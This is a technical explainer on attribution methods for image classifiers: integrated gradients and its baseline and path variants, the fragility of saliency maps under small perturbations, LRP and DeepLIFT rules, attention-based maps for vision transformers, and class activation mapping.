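A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced blends. With five steps in the saturated example, it evaluates the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 and gets 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.4, by the input change of 2 gives 0.8, which is less than the true output change of 1. A gap like this means the sum needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to come within 5% of the true change.

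The check works because integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the values add up to F(x) − F(x′). Completeness implies sensitivity, since if the image and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature must receive the whole change in output. The method also satisfies implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same map, however their layers are arranged. Gradients have this property because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever the intermediate steps.

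More than one method satisfies these axioms. Accumulating the gradients along any smooth path from the baseline to the image gives a complete and implementation-invariant map. For f = xy, suppose x rises from 0 to 1 first and then y does the same. While x is rising, y is 0, so the gradient with respect to x is also 0. The importance of x is therefore 0, and that of y is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable features with equal values. Averages over several paths can satisfy the same requirements. Shapley values, for example, average over all orders of adding the features. A later impossibility theorem shows that a complete and linear method can do no better than guessing on some questions about a network's behaviour.

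The maps can still reveal something specific about a network. For a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs, integrated gradients gave positive values to the rims of lesions and negative values to their interiors. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that the network relies mainly on the boundaries.

### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition, because it contains no objects and gives a class output near zero. But the formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, so a black pixel gets an importance of exactly zero however much the network relies on it. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with an image of a killer whale, whose black parts get no importance. A white baseline would cause the same problem for the white parts. Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives, and each has its own drawback.

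| Baseline | Drawback |
|---|---|
| One colour, such as black | Pixels of that colour get zero |
| The valid image furthest from the photograph | It contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it doesn't represent missing information |
| A blurred copy | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit |
| Random noise | Some noise values happen to match the photograph, and those pixels get too little |
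| Many training photographs, with the results averaged | The calculation needs more samples to settle |

Averaging over training photographs gives a method called expected gradients. It treats an unknown pixel as if it could have any value found in real images.

Sturmfels and colleagues tested the baselines on 1,000 images by removing the pixels that each map ranked highest and measuring the fall in the class score. Training photographs and uniform noise did well. The blurred baseline did equally well when pixels were removed by blurring, which suggests that a baseline does better in this test when it resembles the method of removal, and the researchers did not name a best baseline.

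How sensible an importance map looks is a poor guide to its accuracy. In one experiment, a digit classifier was trained on images in which the brightness of the top left corner revealed the correct digit. A plain edge detector outlined the digit, producing a more sensible-looking map than expected gradients, which marked the corner. Removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied on it heavily.

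### Choosing the path

Other researchers keep the endpoints but change the path between them. On a straight path, every pixel changes at the same rate, and the half-faded images along the way can produce erratic gradients. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) use the network's gradients to change the least important pixels first. In their example of a flower pot, this left less noise outside the pot. Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred photograph and gradually sharpens it. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) split the image mathematically into components and add the most important structures first.

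According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, the variants it compares all preserve completeness. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes a variant that does not. It averages over baselines partway along the straight line, which gives later gradients more weight. Its values therefore sum to less than the full change in output, and the shortfall equals the average output along the path minus the output at the baseline.

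### Replacing the path with distributions: Reveal-IG

All these routes consist of individual images, so the network's response to one odd image along the way can affect the result. Murphy and Shrestha (2026) demonstrate this in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* with functions of two inputs. They placed a small bump in the function far from the point they wanted to explain. When the bump crossed the straight line between the baseline and that point, the integrated gradients values changed substantially, although the function near the point had not.

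Their method, Reveal-IG, replaces each image on the path with a cloud of random images. Each colour value of each pixel has its own bell curve, with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i. At the start, every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, which on the network's normalised scale is noise with roughly the average and spread of ordinary photographs. The means then move to the photograph's actual values while the standard deviations shrink to 0.25, so information about the photograph appears gradually. The method accumulates changes in G, the average class score over the cloud:

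a_i = ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂μ_i · dμ_i/dt + ∂G/∂ℓ_i · dℓ_i/dt) dt, where ℓ_i = log σ_i²

The first term is the importance a pixel gets because its mean moves, and the second is the importance it gets because its uncertainty narrows. The published tests used 50 steps, with 10 random images at each. The values add up to the change in the average score between the first cloud and the last. Because the last cloud still contains noise, completeness holds for the score averaged over noisy copies of the photograph, not for the score of the photograph itself.

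Murphy and Shrestha compared eight methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so a higher number is better. They did this once with pixels ranked by absolute importance and once with only the positive values counted. For a third test, they removed random groups of pixels and calculated how well the sum of a group's importance values correlated with the change in score. They also measured how much of the positive importance fell on the object, using the images with suitable outlines. These are the results for ResNet-50, a CNN:

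| Method | Insertion minus deletion, absolute values | Insertion minus deletion, positive values | Correlation for random groups | Share on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.021 | 0.004 | −0.004 | 0.488 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 | −0.001 | 0.567 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.518 |
| Expected gradients | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.014 | 0.505 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.036 | 0.579 |
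| Integrated decision gradients | 0.177 | 0.100 | 0.021 | 0.614 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.003 | 0.566 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.080 | 0.596 |

Integrated decision gradients, which the table adds to the methods above, gives more weight to the parts of the path where the class score changes quickly. Reveal-IG leads clearly in the two tests that use the sign of the importance values. On a vision transformer it leads in all four tests, scoring 0.495 against 0.269 for the next best method when only positive values count. It seems to be better than earlier path methods at separating evidence for a class from evidence against it. When the sign doesn't matter, blur integrated gradients is about as good on ResNet-50. The gradient and SmoothGrad are bound to do badly in the signed tests, because they measure sensitivity and the tests measure contribution.

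Even the best correlation, 0.08, is very weak, so the values Reveal-IG assigns to a random group of pixels barely predict the effect of removing that group.

Much of the advantage also depends on the noise left at the end of the path. When Murphy and Shrestha reduced the final standard deviation from 0.25 to 1/256, the score for positive values fell from 0.234 to 0.124 and the correlation from 0.080 to 0.035, close to the figures for guided integrated gradients. The gain may therefore come largely from smoothing around the photograph, as in SmoothGrad, and less from using distributions along the whole path. The test did not include integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies, which would have been the natural comparison. Reveal-IG also takes about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.165 for integrated gradients. *FRInGe* (2026) describes another variant that works with distributions.

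### Tiny changes that redraw the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that two almost identical images with the same classification can have very different maps. A doctor comparing two such scans would expect the maps to be similar. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then recomputed the maps from the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the layers.

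After random changes of this size, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, for all three methods. Chance alone would leave only about 2% in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and the maps kept their overall shape.

Deliberate changes distorted the importance maps far more. Ghorbani and colleagues adjusted the image over 300 steps to move importance away from the original top pixels, shift the map's centre or concentrate importance in a chosen area. For a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the importance to a cloud above it, and the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. All three methods could be manipulated, though integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

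Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match any picture they chose. They searched for an altered image x_adv that minimises

‖h(x_adv) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the importance map, h_target the desired map, g the network's full set of outputs, and γ a number that sets how strongly the search penalizes changes to those outputs. The search gave a photograph of a dog the importance map of a cat, and it made another image's map spell out a message that the explanation had been manipulated. The attack worked on six methods, with 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by only about a thousandth.

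An attacker needs access to the network to calculate such changes, so they are unlikely to arise by accident. They matter most when someone has a reason to deceive, for example when a company must show an auditor which features led to a decision.

### Shifting every image by the same amount

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found a different kind of instability. They added the same fixed pattern to every image and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to cancel it. The altered network's outputs for the shifted images are exactly the same as the original network's outputs for the original images, so they argue that the maps should be the same too.

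For example, a unit with weight 2 and no constant outputs 2 for a pixel value of 1. If the shift lowers all values by 1, the pixel becomes 0 and the unit needs a constant of 2 to give the same output. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input falls from 2 to 0, and so does integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. If the baseline is black, the lowest pixel value in use, it moves from 0 to −1 along with the image, and integrated gradients gives 2 both times.

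A patterned shift also changes the maps computed with a black baseline. When Kindermans and colleagues added a faint drawing of a cat to images of handwritten digits, the cat appeared in the maps. For integrated gradients, this happens because the baseline was not shifted too, although they treat it as a failure of the method. The formula depends on the difference between image and baseline, so adding the same cat to the baseline restores the original map exactly. The experiment does show how easily a user can choose a baseline that looks neutral to a person but isn't neutral for the network, especially if the user doesn't know how the images were prepared.

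### Why the maps are fragile, and how to steady them

The max-pooling example, S = max(a, b), also shows that a map can change while the output barely does. At a = 1 and b = 0.99, the gradient is 1 for a and 0 for b. Raising b to 1.01 changes the score by only 0.01, but all the importance moves from a to b. The function has a kink where a and b are equal, and a large ReLU network has a vast number of such kinks.

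For smooth functions, curvature determines how much the gradient changes. A small change δ to the image changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the score. A linear model's second derivatives are all zero, so its gradient map never changes. Ghorbani and colleagues also show, for a simple model, that the relative change in the map can grow with the number of pixels, because the effects of thousands of tiny changes can add up.

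Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All the images that give the same class score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker moves the image along the surface, which keeps the score constant. Where the surface bends sharply, a small move greatly changes the gradient's direction.

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient map accurately measures the network's sensitivity both before and after the attack, and that the sensitivity itself changes abruptly between the two images. A gradient map therefore describes only the image it was computed for, and may not hold even for a copy that looks the same.

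One repair is to smooth the network only while computing the map. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)), which rounds off the kink. Their bound on how far a map can change is proportional to β, so a smaller β gives a steadier map, and a value of about 1 worked well. For a network with one layer, they prove that using softplus is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise. Softplus takes one pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50. Both methods largely undid the manipulations and were harder to attack directly. However, the softplus map describes a smoothed version of the network, not quite the one that made the decision.

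Training a smoother network avoids that mismatch. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) tried three changes to training: keeping the weights small, using softplus throughout, and adding a penalty on the size of the Hessian. An exact Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimated its size from random directions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, each change made the maps more stable, and combining all three worked best. The main experiments added random noise to the images, which is a weaker test than a deliberate attack. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) describes a training method that more directly targets the ranking of the most important features, which many users rely on.

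## Importance from passing the class score back through the layers

Backpropagation computes the gradient by sending a signal from the class score back to the pixels, one layer at a time. Researchers can change the rules of this backward pass without changing the network. Some changes block part of the signal to get a cleaner picture, and others pass back shares of the class score instead. Most of these methods still need only one backward pass. But the numbers assigned to the pixels are no longer derivatives, so their meaning depends on the new rules.

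### Gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

The gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation differ in how they pass the signal back through a rectifier (ReLU). Suppose a rectifier received the input y when the network processed the image, and the signal R now arrives from the layer above. The gradient method passes R on if y is positive, because a unit whose output is held at zero doesn't respond to small changes. DeconvNet passes R on if R is positive, whatever the value of y. Guided backpropagation passes R on only if both are positive.

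| Input y | Signal R from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, built DeconvNet to show which pattern in an image activated a chosen unit. They keep that unit's activation, set all others in its layer to zero and run the layers in reverse. Max pooling discards the position of each maximum, so they record these positions, called switches, in the forward pass and use them in the reverse pass. They set negative values to zero because feature maps after a rectifier are never negative, so their reconstructions shouldn't be either. In one case, the image patches that most activated a feature map seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the feature map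 responded to grass in the background.

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation a year later, for a network with no pooling layers and therefore no switches. DeconvNet gave no recognisable pictures for the higher layers of that network. The paper reports that guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures, with or without switches.

Blocking negative signals can also remove real evidence. At x = 0.5, the saturating function from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), has a gradient of 1, so raising x raises the output. But the signal that reaches the rectifier is −1, which DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both block, so they give x a value of zero even though it is the only input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, add that both methods can miss inputs that count against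 a class.

### Sharing out the class score

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the class score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs, and so on down to the pixels. The shares, called relevances, must add up to the class score in every layer, which gives the map completeness relative to zero.

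The basic rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input sent it. If input i has activation a_i and reaches unit k through the weight w_ik, it sent z_ik = a_i w_ik, and

R_i = Σ_k (z_ik / Σ_h z_hk) · R_k

The inner sum runs over all the inputs of unit k, and the outer sum adds up what input i gets from every unit it feeds.

Suppose a unit has inputs 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and a relevance of 1. The inputs contribute 3 and −2, which add up to 1, so the basic rule gives them relevances of 3 and −2. The second input's relevance is negative because it lowered the sum.

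Relevances can become very large when the positive and negative amounts nearly cancel. If the second weight were −1.45, the inputs would send 3 and −2.9, and dividing by their sum of 0.1 would turn a relevance of 1 into 30 and −29. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small number ε to the size of the denominator. With the original weights and ε = 1, the denominator is 2 and the inputs get 1.5 and −1. Half of the relevance is lost, so the map no longer adds up to the class score. ε is usually much smaller, but some relevance is still lost.

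Other rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. The positive-only rule divides the relevance only among the inputs with positive contributions. The alpha-beta rule divides α times the relevance among those inputs and −β times the relevance among the inputs with negative contributions, with α − β = 1 so the total stays the same. The gamma rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before applying the basic rule. It equals the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows.

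| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The basic rule amounts to an older method, gradient times input. In the example, the gradient is (3, −1) and the inputs are (1, 2), so multiplying them also gives 3 and −2. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the two methods are equivalent, up to a scaling factor, when LRP uses its original rules without terms like ε. The basic rule therefore has the same weakness at saturated units as gradient times input. LRP is a distinct method only when it uses the other rules, and the choice among them matters a great deal.

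### Deriving a rule: deep Taylor decomposition

Conservation alone doesn't determine that choice. Giving every pixel an equal share of the class score conserves the total, and so does giving all of it to the first pixel. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) looked for a principle from which to derive the rules.

They start from a root point, an input close to the original for which the output is zero. For a "building" score, it might be the same photograph with the building blurred. A first-order Taylor expansion at the root point x̃ gives each pixel p the relevance

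R_p = ∂f/∂x_p (at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p)

Finding a good root point for a whole network is slow, and the terms the Taylor expansion omits may be large. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one unit at a time, where the problem is easy.

The unit above shows how this leads to the positive-only rule. Its inputs come from earlier rectifiers, so they can't be negative. Montavon and colleagues look for a root by shrinking only the inputs with positive weights. The unit computes 3 × 1 − 2 = 1, and lowering the first input to 2/3 brings the result to zero, so the root point is (2/3, 2). The first input gets 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, and the second gets 0 because it has not moved.

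A different search for the root point gives a different rule. If the inputs can take any value, the nearest root point is (0.7, 2.1), and the relevances are 0.9 and 0.1, in proportion to the squared weights. A third version, for the first layer, uses the lowest and highest possible pixel values. Montavon and colleagues tested it on pairs of handwritten digits, with a network that had to detect one digit and ignore the other. The map covered the target digit completely, while squared gradients also marked the empty border of the image.

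The theory explains where the positive-only rule comes from, but it doesn't show that the rule is right. Montavon and colleagues require every relevance to be zero or positive, which they say assumes that the model contains no contradictory evidence. But the unit in the example received contradictory evidence of −2 from its second input, which the rule leaves out.

### DeepLIFT: differences from a reference

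Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, runs the network on the image and on a reference input, such as a black image, and records the difference in each unit's activation. It then passes the difference in output back through the layers. The importance values satisfy completeness, with the reference as the baseline.

At a rectifier, the usual rule, called Rescale, replaces the derivative with the ratio of the two differences:

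m = Δoutput / Δinput

These ratios multiply from layer to layer as derivatives do. For the saturating function at x = 2 with a reference of 0, the rectifier's input, 1 − x, falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is −1/−2 = 1/2. The weights before and after the rectifier are both −1, so the multiplier for x is also 1/2. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in x gives an importance of 1, the full change in output. Integrated gradients gives the same answer but needs many gradient evaluations, whereas DeepLIFT needs one backward pass.

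DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in importance scores. A rectifier with an added constant of −10 outputs 0 for an input of 9.99 and 0.01 for an input of 10.01. Gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10.01 between these two inputs, while DeepLIFT, with a reference input of zero, rises only from 0 to 0.01.

The Rescale rule can still divide credit badly. A network can compute the smaller of two inputs as min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b). At a = 2 and b = 1, with a reference of zero, Rescale gives all the credit to b, although the output would be zero without a. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs could be added gives each 0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues designed a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative differences separately and comes closer to such averages.

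### Maps that hardly depend on the class

The pictures from guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP look convincing because they follow the outlines of objects. Two theoretical papers found that this match may have little to do with the network's decision.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, studied a small CNN with random weights, which can't recognise anything. They proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever class is chosen. A random filter is active on a patch of the image only if its weights point partly in the same direction as the patch's pixel values, so the average of the active filters resembles the patch. The gradient adds these filters using random positive and negative weights from the layer above, which cancel out and leave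 noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, so the sum still resembles the patch.

Small filters are essential to the reconstruction. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse reconstruction than a CNN with 64 filters. In the random CNN, DeconvNet produced noise without max pooling but a recognisable image with it, because the pooling switches carry information about the image. Simonyan and colleagues had already described DeconvNet as an approximate reconstruction of each layer's input.

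Trained weights are not random, so the proof doesn't cover real classifiers directly. Nie and colleagues argue that training mainly determines which patches appear in the map. For example, early filters respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear. They compared maps for pairs of randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet images, using VGG-16, a CNN with 16 weight layers. The gradient maps differed far more between classes than those from DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby". The gradient map changed a lot, but the other two barely changed and so didn't reflect the new label.

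Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related problem in LRP. Under the positive-only rule, every unit divides its relevance into positive fractions, and repeating this division gradually erases the differences between classes. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. If one class starts with all its relevance on the left and another with all of it on the right, their left/right splits are 60/40 and 40/60 after one layer, and 52/48 and 48/52 after two.

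| Layers passed | First class (left, right) | Second class (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 60%, 40% | 40%, 60% |
| 2 | 52%, 48% | 48%, 52% |
| 5 | 50.02%, 49.98% | 49.98%, 50.02% |

Each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The choice of class can then change the map's overall strength or sign, but not its pattern. Negative fractions can prevent this. If each unit passed 150% to the unit directly below it and −50% to the other unit, the total would stay the same and the gap between the classes would double at every layer.

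The effect is strong in real networks. For a photograph with a Persian cat and a spaniel, positive-only LRP gave almost identical maps for the two classes on VGG-16. Sixt and colleagues then took 200 ImageNet images and measured how similar the map for the correct class was to the map for a random one, on a scale where 1 means identical. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 was affected even though it uses negative relevance, but the basic rule and DeepLIFT were not. In DeepLIFT, positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when the researchers removed that interaction, the method failed as well.

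This also explains why LRP gave the same map for the zebra and elephant classes. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed for so long because pictures in standard image collections mostly show one object. When a picture has only one object, a map that marks it looks right for any class.

### Replies: mixing rules, and reading the maps differently

LRP's developers wrote in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets. Montavon and colleagues reported in 2017 that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on the CNN CaffeNet, while the positive-only rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

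The usual remedy is to use different rules in different layers. The basic rule distinguishes between classes but gives noisy maps if applied throughout the network, so practitioners generally use it only in the upper layers, according to *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023). *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a widely recommended combination of the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle layers and the pixel-range rule from deep Taylor decomposition at the input.

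Sixt and colleagues found that mixing the basic and alpha-beta rules helps only partly. On VGG-16, which ends in three fully connected layers, the class could now make whole areas of the map stronger or weaker, but the fine detail within each area still came from the convolutional layers and hardly depended on the class. The mixture didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. On the way back, an averaging step after that layer gives every position the same relevance vector, and the alpha-beta rule is applied from there. A mixed-rule map of a network like VGG-16 may therefore show roughly where the evidence for a class lies, but its fine outlines are not very reliable. These experiments did not include mixtures with the gamma rule, which keeps some negative relevance in every layer.

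Subtracting the other classes' map from the chosen class's map makes the difference between them visible. Sixt and colleagues object that both maps have already lost most of the class information, so the subtraction uses only the little that remains.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends these maps differently. It accepts that randomising a network's weights can leave the maps nearly unchanged, and argues that they represent the input information used in the decision rather than a score for each input. Such a map could still be useful, for example to see which details the early layers keep. But it would not be an importance map in the sense used here, because it would not show how much each pixel mattered for one class.

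### Why attention weights are not importance values

Self-attention in a vision transformer weights the image patches when it mixes their vectors, so the class token's weights in the last layer seem to provide a built-in importance map that can be laid over the image.

The weights don't measure influence on a class, however. They are the same for "zebra" as for "elephant", and they give only the proportions in which the vectors are mixed, not what each vector adds to the class score. Suppose the class token gives patch A a weight of 0.8 and patch B a weight of 0.2. If A's vector would add 0.1 to the score at full weight and B's would add 2, A contributes 0.08 and B contributes 0.4. By the last layer, the vector at A's position also contains information from other patches. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) note in *DAVE* that raw attention maps often include a lot of background noise.

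Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, deals with the mixing by multiplying the attention matrices of all layers. Suppose the class token gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to positions A and B in the second layer. In the first layer, the weights on patches A and B were 0.5 and 0.5 for position A, and 0.1 and 0.9 for position B. Patch A's total is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38, and patch B's is 0.62, so patch B now ranks above patch A. Rollout still uses only attention weights, so its map is the same for every class.

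Chefer and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with methods that multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight before combining the layers. In the example with A and B, the products are 0.08 and 0.4, and they would differ for another class. One of the methods also uses relevance from an LRP-style backward pass.

### Relevance rules for transformers

LRP has to be modified to work on a transformer. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) identifies two operations that break conservation. Layer normalisation rescales each patch's vector by that vector's own mean and spread, and the softmax computes attention weights that depend on the image.

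A patch can affect the class score by supplying content and by changing other patches' attention weights. AttnLRP, published in 2024, has rules for passing relevance back through both routes, including the softmax. Several other methods treat the attention weights as fixed and follow only the content. Their maps explain the decision given those weights, so a region that matters only because it changes the weights receives no relevance.

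Wróbel and colleagues' method, DAVE, takes the fixed-weights approach and derives it from the product rule for derivatives. Apart from an added constant, each transformer layer multiplies its input X by an operator L(X) that itself depends on X. The derivative therefore has two parts:

derivative = L(X) + (change in L as X changes) · X

DAVE keeps the first part and drops the second. If L(x) = x, the layer computes x², which is 9 at x = 3. The derivative there is 6, with 3 coming from each part. Gradient times input gives 18, twice the output, while the first part times the input gives 9, which equals the output. Wróbel and colleagues drop the second part mainly because it can amplify tiny changes in the image.

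The resulting map often shows a grid along the patch borders. To remove it, DAVE makes 50 copies of the image with small rotations and added noise, computes a map for each, rotates the maps back and averages them. The grid doesn't rotate with the image, so rotating back misaligns the grids and averaging blurs them, while the evidence in the image lines up again.

Wróbel and colleagues tested how well DAVE and other methods locate objects in ImageNet images. They measured how often the strongest point of the map fell on the object, and how much of the map's total lay inside the box people had drawn around it. The table gives both as percentages for a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and for DeiT-III, a transformer of the same size with improved training.

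| Method | Strongest point, ViT-B/16 | Strongest point, DeiT-III | Share in box, ViT-B/16 | Share in box, DeiT-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7 | 30.0 | 55.3 | 67.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9 | 31.7 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 53.8 | 60.8 | 77.7 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 55.0 | 52.3 | 80.8 | 81.9 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 65.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |

DAVE placed the strongest point most accurately on all four conventional transformers in the study, with a lead of about 1 to 12 points. Its share of importance inside the box was close to that of Chefer and colleagues' method, which works with whole patches and needs much less computation. These results are only weak evidence of faithfulness. To test faithfulness, the researchers removed pixels starting with the least important. The class probability held up best with DAVE, though they report this only as curves.

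### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* puts gradients and LRP into one framework by describing the backward pass as a two-player game on the network's graph. Play starts at the class score and moves down through the layers. At each unit, the player whose turn it is chooses which input to visit next, and crossing a negative weight passes the turn to the other player. A pixel's importance is the total weight of the paths that reach it on the first player's turn minus the total weight of those that reach it on the second player's.

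One version of the game gives exactly the gradient of a ReLU network. Another gives the alpha-beta rule and adds a temperature, τ, which controls how strongly play favours the largest contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1, play moves to them with probabilities of 75% and 25% at τ = 1, as in LRP. At τ = 0.5 the contributions are in effect squared, so the probabilities become 90% and 10%.

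The framework is also relevant to the dispute over lost class information. When the researchers randomised a network's weights layer by layer, the distribution of paths changed sharply from the first layer onwards, even where the final maps kept much of their structure. The backward calculation therefore depends on the weights, but adding up all the paths that end at a pixel can hide this dependence, so the objection still holds for anyone who sees only the map.

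The researchers compared their method with others on 565 ImageNet images with exact object outlines. They first tuned every adjustable method on separate images to get the best localisation. For faithfulness, they removed the 20% of pixels that each map ranked highest and tracked the network's output, so a low score is good. They also measured how far each map could move when the image changed slightly. These are the results for ViT-B/16:

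| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Pixel removal (lower is better) | Largest change in the map (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| Chefer and colleagues, with relevance | 0.615 | 7.60 | 1.062 |
| Chefer and colleagues, without relevance | 0.533 | 7.62 | 0.525 |
| LRP with the gamma rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
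| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Game, equal to the alpha-beta rule | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Game, tuned for localisation | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

The tuned game has the best localisation, and the researchers report that it also localised better than DAVE. But its maps were less faithful than SmoothGrad's and far less stable than the untuned game's. Tuning it for faithfulness instead lowered the pixel-removal score to 6.78, still worse than AttnLRP and the gamma rule. The researchers acknowledge that sharper maps may leave out evidence outside the object that the network used.

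AttnLRP's lead in pixel removal suggests that it is worth passing relevance through the softmax, although AttnLRP differs from the other methods in other ways too. The gamma rule came close without treating the softmax specially, and combined good localisation with good stability. Rankings depend heavily on the test. In Wróbel and colleagues' study, which used default settings, AttnLRP was well behind Chefer and colleagues' method on the share inside the box. It was slightly ahead on localisation here, after tuning and with exact outlines instead of boxes.

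## Importance from the last feature maps: class activation mapping

Layer-wise relevance propagation and related methods carry the class score back through every layer, and their maps can lose most of the class information along the way. Class activation mapping (CAM) goes back only as far as the last feature maps of a CNN, combines them into one coarse map for the class, and enlarges that map to the size of the photograph.

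Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) explain in *Grad-CAM* why the last convolutional layers are a good place to measure importance. Units in these layers respond to class-specific patterns such as object parts, while units in early layers respond to small local features. The last layers' feature maps also keep the position of each pattern, which the fully connected layers at the end of many networks lose.

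### Splitting the class score between positions

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for networks that end in global average pooling. This step reduces each of the last feature maps to its average, and a single fully connected layer then computes a weighted sum of the averages. If A_k(i, j) is the activation of map k at position (i, j), w_k is the weight from map k to the class, and Z is the number of positions, the class score is

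S = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i, j) = (1/Z) Σ_ij Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j)

Changing the order of the sums gives each position its own share. The class activation map is therefore

M(i, j) = Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j)

Its average equals the class score, apart from any added constant, so CAM satisfies completeness for the positions in the grid.

Suppose a network has two 2-by-2 feature maps, [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 2]], with weights 0.5 and −1 for a class. The class activation map is their weighted sum, [[2, 0], [0, −2]]. The top left raises the class score and the bottom right lowers it by the same amount, so the score is 0.

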